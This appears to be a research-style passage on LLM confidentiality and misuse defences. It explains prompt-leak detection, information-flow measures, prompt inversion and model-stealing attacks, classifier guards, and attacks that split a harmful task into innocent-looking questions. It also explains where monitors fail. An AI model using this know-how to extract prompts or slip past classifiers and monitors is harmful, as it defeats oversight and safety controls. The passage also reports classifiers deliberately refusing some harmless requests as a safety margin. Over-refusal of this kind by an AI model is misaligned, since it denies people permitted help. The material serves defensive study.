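Before deployment, the operator collects two sets of answers. The model writes one set without the prompt, in response to a request that has nothing to do with it. It writes the other with the prompt in place, in response to queries meant to make it repeat its instructions in several languages. The operator computes M for every answer and fits a bell curve (a normal distribution) to each set. If g_other and g_zero are the heights of the two curves, the ratio that PromptKeeper uses is

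Λ̃ = g_other(M) / g_zero(M)

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaking answers have an average M of −0.4, answers written without the prompt have an average of −1.2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.25. The operator chooses α = 0.05, the value Jiang and colleagues use in most of their experiments.

With these curves, 5% of leaking answers have an M below −0.81. The ratio at that point is about 0.87, so 0.87 is the cut-off c. Two new answers arrive:

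| M of the new answer | Height of the leak curve | Height of the no-prompt curve | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.16 | 0.09 | 12.9 | Flag |
| −1.1 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 0.02 | Clear |

Because the curves overlap, the test also wrongly flags about 6% of the harmless answers written without the prompt, those with an M above −0.81. To miss fewer leaks, the operator can lower α to 0.01, but the cut-off for M then falls to −0.98 and false alarms rise to 19%. Jiang and colleagues varied α from 0.01 to 0.5 in their own experiments. Larger values let the assistant follow its prompt more closely and made attacks somewhat more successful.

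### Predictability as a stand-in for leakage

Replacing an answer with its average makes the test practical, but M measures how predictable an answer is. An answer can be predictable without leaking the hidden text, as with a standard confirmation that the insurer has received a claim. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* attributes PromptKeeper's false alarms to a related problem, namely that the likelihoods of harmless answers vary more in realistic applications than the test assumes.

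Short leaks cause the opposite error. Suppose the assistant writes a 200-token answer about lost luggage, and 20 of those tokens are answer B. With the invented numbers above, the 20 tokens might average −0.4 and the other 180 might average −1.2. The whole answer has an M of −1.12, so it easily passes the test. An API key in a long explanation could go undetected in the same way. The test is better at catching an answer that recites the prompt than one that mentions a single rule, which suits an operator worried about cloning.

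The second set of answers has the same bias. In theory, f_other covers every answer that depends on the prompt at all, but in practice the operator fits it to answers that repeat the prompt. The test therefore checks whether an answer looks more like a repetition of the prompt than like something the model would write with no prompt. This is useful to know, but it doesn't establish whether mutual information is zero. One answer to one fixed prompt can't establish that, because mutual information describes how answers vary as prompts vary.

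The test also has practical limits. Customers of many commercial models cannot get the token probabilities it needs. The operator also has to fit new curves for each prompt. A fixed prompt requires this only once, but an application that adds different retrieved passages to every query effectively has a new prompt each time. Jiang and colleagues suggest storing the curves for a limited set of templates, or estimating the likelihoods with a smaller model. They leave open whether a smaller model would rank answers in the same order.

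Later work has used token probabilities before the model writes anything. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) append a sentence to the user's query and measure the probability the model assigns to it. A general statement that the model is about to disclose the hidden text worked better than the text's opening words. Across eleven models, it gave a randomly chosen attack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless query at least 94% of the time, even with attacks and hidden texts that were not in the training data. The method also worked when attacks asked for a translation or another rewording instead of a copy. But it only identifies suspicious queries, which may still get harmless answers.

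### Dependence is not harm

Taken literally, a rule that answers must not depend on the prompt at all would prevent the assistant from doing its job. The prompt makes the insurer's assistant talk about claims, keep a certain tone and decline to give legal advice, and an attentive customer can learn something about the prompt from each of these behaviors. A prompt that had no effect on the answers would be useless to the insurer.

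Jiang and colleagues agree that zero leakage is not a practical operating point, and write that the only way to get perfect privacy is to withhold the prompt from the model. They use zero leakage as an "anchor", a reference from which to judge real answers, while α lets the operator decide how strict to be. This is a fair reply to the charge that PromptKeeper demands the impossible, because a reference point does not have to be achievable.

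It doesn't answer a second objection, that how much an answer depends on the prompt is different from how much harm it does. Suppose the prompt gives the assistant a name, which the insurer picked from a list of 1,000. An answer signed with that name conveys about 10 bits of information about the prompt, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If an outsider thinks that any of 100 approval limits is equally likely, an answer that states the limit conveys only 6.6 bits. The name counts as the bigger leak by this measure, even though the insurer wants every customer to see it.

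Changing α would not help, because α is an error rate. Setting it to 0.05 means accepting that the test will miss about one in twenty answers of the kind used to fit the leak curve. It doesn't limit disclosure to 5% of the prompt, or make revealing the approval limit count for more than revealing the assistant's name. The operator has to make that distinction separately by marking which parts of the prompt are protected, as the definition of leakage already requires.

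Reconstruction from ordinary answers is harder to deal with. Jiang and colleagues also tested an attack in which a trained model guesses the prompt from 64 answers to everyday questions about an assistant. Against the undefended Llama model, the guesses had a cosine similarity of 90.9, compared with 83.0 when the model had no prompt to leak. They scored only 5.4 out of 100 for shared phrases, compared with 1.9 without a prompt. The attacker therefore recovered some of the meaning and very little of the wording, but the meaning may be enough for a competitor who wants to build a similar product.

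The definition counts a guess based on the 64 answers as leakage if it is good enough, but it doesn't identify which answers the operator should have stopped. Each may be what an ordinary customer needed. A control could combine each new answer with the earlier ones in the conversation and compare them all against the protected text. This would help against an attacker who stays in one conversation, but not against one who opens a new account for every question. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* therefore does not claim that low measured leakage proves confidentiality.

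The reconstruction view works well for the insurer's clearer cases. Answer D is disclosure because it prints the API key. Answer C is also disclosure if the insurer has marked its tool definitions as protected, even if `pay_claim` is well built. Answer B is disclosure because it conveys the rule, even though a detector that looks for shared wording would miss it. Answer E, which says that a claim for 1,900 euros would be approved at once, reconstructs nothing alone. A customer can combine it with other answers to reconstruct the hidden text, but by then the control has already let answer E through.

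## The view that disclosure is whatever a recipient can work out about the system

On the third view, an answer discloses whatever its recipient can infer from it about the protected information, whether from its wording, a refusal or the numbers sent with the text. Answer E is therefore disclosure, because the customer can infer that the approval limit is at least 1,900 euros. Computer scientists developed two versions of this idea long before LLMs. Noninterference requires that the recipient can infer nothing about the protected information, and quantitative information flow measures how much they can infer.

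### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference as a formal definition of security. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it simply: one party does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. To test this, take the full sequence of actions that a machine has processed, α, and delete every action by parties that must not influence the observer. Call what remains purge(α). The machine is secure if, for every action a that the observer might take next,

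output of a after α = output of a after purge(α)

The observer then cannot tell whether the deleted actions ever happened.

For the travel insurer, the action to hide is setting the limit. An LLM's answers vary from run to run even with an unchanged prompt, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. For any question q, any answer r and any two possible limits s and s′, noninterference requires

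Pr(r given q and s) = Pr(r given q and s′)

Answer E fails, because an accurate assistant would give it if the limit were 2,000 euros but not if it were 1,500. "We'll let you know once you have submitted the claim" passes, provided the assistant is equally likely to write it whatever the limit is. The insurer can ensure this by keeping the limit out of the model's context, as OWASP advises.

Rushby was mainly interested in systems that have to let some information through. A device that encrypts messages must leave the addresses readable so that the network can deliver them. In a military system, information may pass from a higher classification to a lower one only through a trusted "downgrader". An output control sits in a similar place, between the model and the customer. Rushby's method can establish that information has no other way out, but deciding what the permitted channel should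 let through is a separate problem.

### Counting the bits

Quantitative information flow takes up that problem. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, starts from a simple piece of accounting:

initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty

If a secret has n equally likely values, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits. Suppose again that the insurer's limit is a multiple of 100 euros, up to 10,000, and that an outsider thinks all 100 values are equally likely. The outsider's initial uncertainty is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

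An answer that amounts to "approved" or "not approved" gives at most one bit on average, and only when the two outcomes are equally likely does it give that much. For someone who knows nothing else, answer E rules out the 18 limits below 1,900 euros and leaves 82, a gain of 0.29 bits. If the assistant had replied that such a claim needs review, only those 18 limits would remain, a gain of 2.47 bits. The average gain, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.68 bits.

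These small amounts add up. An outsider could find the limit by filing seven claims, but asking the assistant about hypothetical claims takes only seven messages. With the real limit at 2,000 euros, the exchange could go like this:

| Claim asked about (euros) | Answer | Limits still possible | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,100 | Not approved | 50 (100 to 5,000) | 1.00 |
| 2,600 | Not approved | 25 (100 to 2,500) | 1.00 |
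| 1,300 | Approved | 13 (1,300 to 2,500) | 0.94 |
| 1,900 | Approved | 7 (1,900 to 2,500) | 0.89 |
| 2,200 | Not approved | 3 (1,900 to 2,100) | 1.22 |
| 2,000 | Approved | 2 (2,000 and 2,100) | 0.58 |
| 2,100 | Not approved | 1 (2,000) | 1.00 |

The gains add up to the 6.64 bits, apart from rounding. Six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 64 limits, so no method is certain to succeed with fewer than seven. None of the answers quotes the prompt, and a filter that checked each one separately would have no reason to block it. The fourth answer is answer E, which gives three times as much information here as it gave a newcomer.

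An outsider who can choose each question after reading the previous answer needs far fewer questions. Someone who had to fix all the questions in advance would need 99 to be sure of the limit, one for each boundary between neighbouring values. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* lists this difference as one of two important issues in the field, along with the choice of leakage measure.

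Smith's main point is that measuring leakage by its average can hide a serious risk. Two programs adapted from Smith's examples show this, each handling a secret with 65,536 equally likely values. The first prints the whole secret in one case out of eight and otherwise prints the number 1, which leaks 2.17 bits on average. The second always prints the last three binary digits, which leaks 3 bits. The second program leaks more on average but always leaves 8,192 possible values, whereas the first sometimes reveals the secret completely.

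Smith therefore proposes measuring how likely an observer is to guess the secret on the first try. If V is the probability of the most likely value, the remaining uncertainty is log₂(1/V), known as min-entropy. The choice of measure matters for credentials. Suppose the insurer's assistant prints a random 128-bit API key in one conversation out of a thousand. The average leak is 0.13 bits per conversation, less than the 0.68 for a question about a 1,900-euro claim. Under min-entropy, the key leaks 118 bits and the question leaks 1, which is much closer to how an insurer would rank them.

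### Reconstruction from ordinary answers

The seven questions are meant to reveal a single number, but Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, tried to recover whole prompts. They trained a model, output2prompt, to read 64 answers to ordinary questions about an assistant and guess the prompt behind them. On prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from descriptions of real applications, the guesses had a cosine similarity of 98.1 out of 100 to the originals, and a judging model rated 99% of them likely to produce similar outputs. On 29 prompts from real applications, the figures fell to 89.9 and 65.5%, and the guesses shared little of the original wording.

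The similarity figure for real applications is less impressive than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues found that the same attack scored 83.0 even when there was no prompt to leak. Output2prompt also cannot recover an instruction that has not affected the answers, such as a second role that the assistant adopts only when a user types a certain keyword. Still, its questions look like ordinary users' questions, so filtering out hostile queries does not help. Its creators concluded, as OWASP does, that nobody should treat prompts as secrets.

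The method in *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) needed only five answers and no training to infer a prompt. Recovering the exact words has been harder. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) reported that no existing method could do it reliably from a model's text or token scores alone. The paper's own method needs access to the model's internals and recovered passages of up to 17 tokens. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to predict text in reverse, from the response back to the prompt.

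All these methods use answers related to the prompt. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found leaks in unrelated answers. They told eight commercial models to keep a random number secret, and all eight refused direct requests for it. The researchers then trained a decoder for each model to guess the number from the model's answers to harmless, unrelated requests. With two-digit numbers, which carry the same 6.64 bits as the insurer's limit, the best decoders recovered every test number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit numbers, they recovered 82% from Opus. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked little with two digits and nothing measurable with four.

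Fairoze and colleagues think suppression causes the leak. A model that has to protect a number tends to avoid it when producing other numbers, and a decoder can learn to detect that avoidance. This would explain why stricter instructions made Opus leak more. A decoder identified 5% of digits when the confidentiality instruction was one line and 64% when it was a long policy, while random guessing gets 10%. Models that suppressed more also leaked more, though this mostly reflects the difference between the two resistant models and the rest.

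The attack works only if the decoder knows how long the secret is, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing. The effect was also weaker in prose. When the secret was whether a given fact about a user was in Opus's context, the decoder detected 14% of the facts that were there, against 8% for a judging model with the same rate of false alarms. The results still count against any control that only reads the text, because the text contains nothing objectionable. Fairoze and colleagues argue that a defence would have to make a model's outputs nearly independent of the secret, which is noninterference again. Developers might train for that when a secret has a small, known set of values, but nobody can list the alternatives for a secret in free text.

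### Token probabilities

Some providers let developers see the probabilities a model assigned to possible tokens, and these can reveal facts about the model itself. A model calculates scores for tens of thousands of possible next tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers. The scores can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as the list has entries, so someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out the list's length, called the model's width. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the widths and entire final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

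The attack worked by requesting probabilities while using logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the chance of chosen tokens. The researchers warned the affected providers in December 2023. By early March 2024, Google and OpenAI had limited use of the two features together, according to the researchers' post about the paper (2024). That made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

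Probabilities still reveal information without that setting. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, presented in 2026, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the numerical format a model uses from 20 of them, all returned by one request. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use a 16-bit format, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32 bits. Revealing the format seems to do little harm, but on this view it counts as disclosure if the provider wanted it hidden. Revealing hidden prompts is more serious. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir and Finlayson (2025) used probabilities from several steps of an answer to exactly recover 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier methods did. On one test set, the share recovered rose from 17% to 60%.

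Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, compared these channels on a common scale. They attacked seven models to extract system prompts, get past safety restrictions and recover material that a model was supposed to have forgotten. An attacker who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's written reasoning cut it to a few dozen. For attackers who adapted their queries as they went, doubling the leaked bits roughly halved the number of queries. The insurer can leave out token probabilities without loss, because its customers have no use for them, but withholding reasoning is a harder choice.

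### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out long reasoning before their final answer, and commercial providers often show users only a summary of it. One reason is that raw reasoning may contain harmful content, as OpenAI has warned. Another is that competitors can train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation, and detailed reasoning is valuable training material. According to *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), providers assume that summaries prevent distillation while keeping most of the benefit for users.

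The paper's experiments suggest that the assumption is too optimistic. In them, a model learned to write detailed reasoning from a question, the stronger model's answer and, where available, the summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions did better in mathematics, science and coding than students trained on answers and summaries. The reconstructed reasoning overlapped heavily with the real reasoning where the two could be compared, but it did not have to match to be useful. Correct answers convey part of the ability the provider wants to protect, and an output control could not prevent this without making the answers worse.

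*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) treats a model's reasoning as what needs protecting and asks whether ordinary users can get the model to show it. Answering that requires telling the model's real reasoning apart from a plausible explanation it makes up on request. Such an explanation would not disclose the hidden reasoning, even if a competitor found it useful.

Hiding reasoning also deprives honest users of a way to check how a model reached its answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary. One summary covered only the formatting of the answer and none of the mathematics. The paper also found that Claude Opus 4.8 stated the answer before deriving it in 9 of 18 mathematics solutions, so the derivation may not be a record of how the model found the answer.

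### Setting a limit on the amount

The objection to demanding zero leakage applies here too, because every helpful answer discloses something by this standard. Smith makes the same point about ordinary software. A password checker that rejects a wrong guess reveals that the guess isn't the password, and an election tally reveals something about the votes. The insurer's assistant cannot tell customers whether their claims will go through without helping them narrow down the limit.

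The reply is to cap the amount. A cash machine that rejects a wrong four-digit PIN gives away about 0.00014 bits, and the bank accepts this because it blocks the card after a few attempts. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to LLMs: if each answer leaks at most ℓ bits, n answers leak at most n · ℓ. Kaneko and Baldwin add the attacker's chance of error. To identify one of K equally likely values with an error rate of at most ε, when each answer leaks I bits, an attacker needs at least

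N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log₂ K − 1) / I

answers. For the insurer's 100 possible limits, a 5% error rate and 0.05 bits per answer, that is 107 answers. The assistant would have to be much vaguer than answer E to leak so little.

Before setting a cap, the insurer needs a list of secrets. Otherwise the assistant's name, which conveys 10 bits about the prompt, would use up the allowance before anyone asked about a claim. The insurer also needs some idea of each secret's possible values, which it will not have when the secret is free text. Impermissible information leakage, a measure for unsafe content, also requires first deciding which information matters.

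The insurer must then estimate what the recipient already knows, and a mistake here can make the cap worthless. Suppose it allows each customer 3 bits of information about the limit. If all 100 values are equally likely, about 12 remain possible after that. But an outsider might guess that insurers choose round thousands, which leaves only ten candidates, and 3 bits would reduce these to one or two. Some researchers avoid estimating prior knowledge by using the largest average amount that an answer could leak under any starting beliefs. For a yes-or-no answer this is one bit, so the insurer could allow three such answers per customer, but the outsider who expects a round thousand could still use them to narrow the limit to one or two values.

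Finally, the insurer needs a record of past answers, because the value of answer E depends on the earlier answers. Requiring every customer to log in doesn't stop several people from pooling what they learn, and recognising a pattern is difficult even within one session.

Enforcing the cap can create a side channel, a way of learning hidden information from how a system behaves instead of from what it says. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an email-drafting assistant whose prompt set a limit of 100 words. They tried a control that returned nothing whenever it detected a leak. It blocked statements that named a limit close to 100 and let the others through, so a user could work out the number from which statements were blocked. PromptKeeper instead replaces a leaking answer with one that the model writes from a generic prompt, so the user sees an ordinary reply either way. The insurer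 could similarly give customers who have used up their allowance the same reply to every question about approval, whether the true answer is yes or no. A customer with an honest 1,900-euro claim would then have to submit it to find out whether it would be approved.

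## How disclosure of unsafe content is judged: one answer at a time or by what answers add up to

To keep a model from giving out unsafe content, such as help with making a weapon, developers usually use a classifier that checks each answer separately. As with the insurer's approval limit, the objection is that people can work out something dangerous from several answers even if each one passes the check.

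### From a written policy to a score

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described how Anthropic builds such a classifier. The starting point is a "constitution", a list in plain English of barred and permitted kinds of content. In the one for chemical weapons, the barred list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and common medications. Without the permitted list, the classifier would flag far too many harmless answers about chemicals. The rest of the process has five steps:

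1. A model without safety training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
3. Anthropic trains a language model on the examples, and on a stock of harmless text, to estimate how likely an answer is to be harmful.
4. Anthropic chooses a threshold for this score. It tries many values, discards those that cause too many false alarms on ordinary conversations, and keeps the one that catches the most jailbreaks.
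5. In use, the classifier updates its score with every token the model writes. If the score passes the threshold, the application stops the answer there.

Checking an answer as it is written means users don't have to wait for the finished text, but it makes classification harder. Each training example has one label for the whole text, and a harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph. If a harmless answer opens with the same paragraph, a classifier trained equally on every token will learn to score that paragraph at about 0.5, even though it is harmless.

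Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, deal with this in Anthropic's newer system by giving the most weight in training to the places where the classifier rates harm as most likely. The classifier can then score the shared paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty. They also average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

The older system checked the question and the answer separately. Attackers exploited this by getting the model to answer in a code that looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the question. The newer system checks the question and answer together.

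It also works in two stages to save money. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of numbers the model already computes while writing, screens all traffic. About 5.5% is suspicious enough to go to a separate language model, and the final score combines both results in nearly equal parts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a test that needed little computation rejected most candidates before more demanding tests ran.

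### Blocked answers, false alarms and cost

Sharma and colleagues ran two main tests on different versions of the system. In the first, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a method that made the prototype answer all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

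The second test used a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. Software generated 5,681 attacks by combining known and new techniques, all of kinds left out of the training data. The guarded model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These results are good, but the 405 people never attacked this version, and its false alarm rate was higher on chemistry questions than overall.

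Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs. They recorded a serious weakness when a single attack method got usefully detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer checked separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
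| Question and answer checked together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large fall in cost is clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries and just under four in 198,000, so the actual counts of two and one could partly be luck. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

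The low refusal rates depend on where a company sets the threshold and what it wants to block. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could really help someone develop a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), rewriting the constitution in more detail and retraining the classifier then cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

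Anthropic blocks some harmless requests to be on the safe side and calls them a "safety margin". It widened this margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking. False alarms in this margin are therefore partly deliberate, which makes it hard to compare two companies' classifiers by their false alarm rates alone.

### Training the model to write a safer answer

OpenAI has changed how the model itself handles risky questions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of models trained to either comply or refuse. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same facts, because it was responding to the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise.

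Safe-completion training rewards the model for the answer it produces. During training, one grader gives the answer a safety score s and another gives it a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s

In an invented example, a complete but dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details has h = 0.6 and s = 1, for the highest reward of the three, 0.6. A refusal can also score well on helpfulness if it explains the problem and offers a safe alternative.

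Under this policy, an answer counts as harmful if it gives "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would make a harmful act materially easier. A broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable, but a practical guide to stealing cars is not.

Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new safe-completion training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A grading model rated four answers to each prompt. The share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher for GPT-5 Thinking on prompts with an unclear purpose and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 Thinking also differed from o3 in many other ways, a second comparison, between two smaller models that differed only in their safety training, gives better evidence about the method. Human reviewers rated the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, and judged 90%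 of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. The main gain was in helpfulness, while safety was about the same or slightly better.

On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the two smaller models were equally safe. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also milder than o3's, with 14.7% posing a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

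Safe-completion training makes each answer less dangerous, but the graders score one answer at a time. A general explanation gets the full safety score even if the user already has the missing details from elsewhere.

### Measuring what the recipient learns

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring harm by what the recipient knows after all the answers. It contrasts two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" wants the model to produce a forbidden text, so a filter can check for that text. An "inferential adversary" wants the answer to a forbidden question and doesn't care whether any single reply contains it.

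Let p_before be the probability that the recipient gives to the correct answer before talking to the model, and p_after the probability afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible information leakage as

IIL = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the recipient now thinks the correct answer is. By itself it can't distinguish between someone who has learned the answer and someone who still has almost no idea. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. The factor in front separates them:

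| Belief before | Belief after | log(p_after / p_before) | IIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The last row, which is not from the paper, shows a case where the measure may be too lenient. If a project has 20 steps and a person has a 90% chance of getting each one right, they will get all 20 right about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to 82%. Sharma and colleagues stress that non-experts need reliable information because they can't check it themselves, so a small gain in confidence on each question could matter a lot.

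The factor in front also makes early answers seem to reveal little. In the example of the outsider who finds the insurer's limit with seven questions, starting from 100 equally likely values, the forbidden answer is the true limit, 2,000 euros.

| Answers received | Limits still possible | Bits learned | IIL so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 2.00 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 7 | 3.84 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.64 | 1.96 |
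| 7 | 1 | 6.64 | 4.61 |

After four answers the outsider has 58% of the bits, the unit used in quantitative information flow, but IIL has reached only 8% of its final value. Such a low score is reasonable if only the exact limit is useful, but a fraudster doesn't need to know it. The possible limits now run from 1,900 to 2,500 euros, so a claim for 1,900 is certain to pass. IIL depends heavily on which conclusion someone has chosen to forbid.

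### A limit on leakage and what it costs

Glukhov and colleagues next ask what a developer would have to do to guarantee safety by this measure. They use the expected leakage, which averages IIL over the answers the model might give and sums it over only the forbidden conclusions. If the recipient becomes convinced of something permitted or false, that does not count. This avoids the problem with mutual information, under which the name of the insurer's assistant counted as a bigger leak than the approval limit.

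A control provides "information censorship" if the expected leakage stays below a limit, ε, for the worst possible choice of questions and the worst starting beliefs in some assumed range. For k answers, the paper's bound on the total is k × ε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. That term vanishes if the answers are independent of each other once the truth is fixed. (The total can go slightly over k × ε when the recipient is nearly sure to begin with. For someone who is already 90% sure, two independent clues can together leak about 8% more than the sum of their separate leaks.)

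The paper's example of such a control is simple. For each question, it passes on the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a stock reply, such as an empty message. To stay within the limit, it sets

t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from any one question)

or t = 1 if that ratio is greater than 1. Suppose a developer allows a total leakage of 1 over 20 answers, which leaves 0.05 for each. If the most revealing question would leak 0.5 on average, t is 0.1, and nine questions in ten get the stock reply. A user who repeats a question ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one real answer, but the guarantee allows for this because every attempt counts towards k.

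Glukhov and colleagues prove that under this control the model's expected usefulness to an honest user falls to t times what it was, or 10% in the example. The proof relies on two assumptions about the stock reply:

- It reveals nothing about the forbidden answer. This is plausible here because the control decides at random. It is less plausible for a classifier that refuses *because* the answer was harmful.
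- It is worth nothing to the honest user. OpenAI's safe-completions are an attempt to make this false, and if they succeed, the loss is smaller than t suggests.

Like the insurer's cap on bits, the control also needs a list of what to protect and an estimate of what people already believe.

A second theorem covers every control that provides information censorship. It assumes that honest users also come to learn something, and it measures usefulness by how much information they gain about their own question. That gain can be no more than the sum of three quantities:

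- the limit ε;
- the uncertainty about the honest user's question that would remain even for someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one;
- any information that would make an attacker more confident of a permitted conclusion.

For a question about baking, the second quantity is large, because knowing how to make a weapon gives no information about baking. Under the theorem, the model can then be as useful as before. The theorem limits usefulness when honest and malicious people need the same facts. For example, Anthropic's biology announcement notes that making a live vaccine requires scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine is meant to prevent. The proved trade-off is therefore serious for dual-use research, but it may not reduce usefulness elsewhere if the control can distinguish dual-use questions from others.

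*SNEAK* (2026) measured a related trade-off in a game where a model has to hint at a secret to an ally without letting an opponent guess it. Messages that helped the ally more also tended to help the opponent more. Human players did much better than the models, communicating well while leaking less, so current models seem to leak more than they have to. But the game gives the model an ally to inform, while a chatbot usually can't tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one.

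### Later tests of answers in combination

In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues found that a weaker model could get more forbidden information from a guarded model's harmless-looking answers than from a standard jailbreak.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested the idea on harder questions. They argued that many existing safety tests were so easy that an attacker would not need a strong model. Their measure, misuse uplift, is the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with a strong model's help minus the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone. They kept only questions that weak models got wrong, that safety-trained models refused and that several strong models answered identically when they did not refuse. Of 4,800 candidates, only 50 biology questions met these criteria, plus some on cybersecurity.

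Spreading a task over innocent-looking questions gave substantial uplift, even against models that refused nearly all of the original questions. These questions were also harder to detect than jailbreaks when each prompt was checked separately. The test used only fifty questions and treated agreement between models as a proxy for correctness, but the result supports the 2024 finding with newer models. Brown and colleagues conclude that defences need to track users across conversations.

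In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) built a control that tracks what the answers given to each user add up to. Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. After every session, a model reads the assistant's answers and marks which components they supplied. The control adds these to a running list for that user. Repeated or irrelevant answers add nothing. The control flags the user once the list covers a large enough share of the components for any one attack.

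On 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. Magnet caught 75.0%, and about 95% of its flags were correct. A simpler detector, which picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history, caught 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions rather than from Magnet's way of keeping records. The control can only find attacks that experts have listed, and Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker uses one account. Misuse is also far rarer among real users than in a balanced test set, so a much smaller share of flags would be correct in practice.

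Catching an attack also does little good if the flag comes after the damage. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, studied when monitors flagged misuse in about 6,200 artificial conversations between users and agents. They counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than when the user's goal was completed. With the threshold set to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that saw only the current message caught 78% of harmful tasks that had been split into innocent-looking steps, while monitors that saw the whole conversation caught about 95%.

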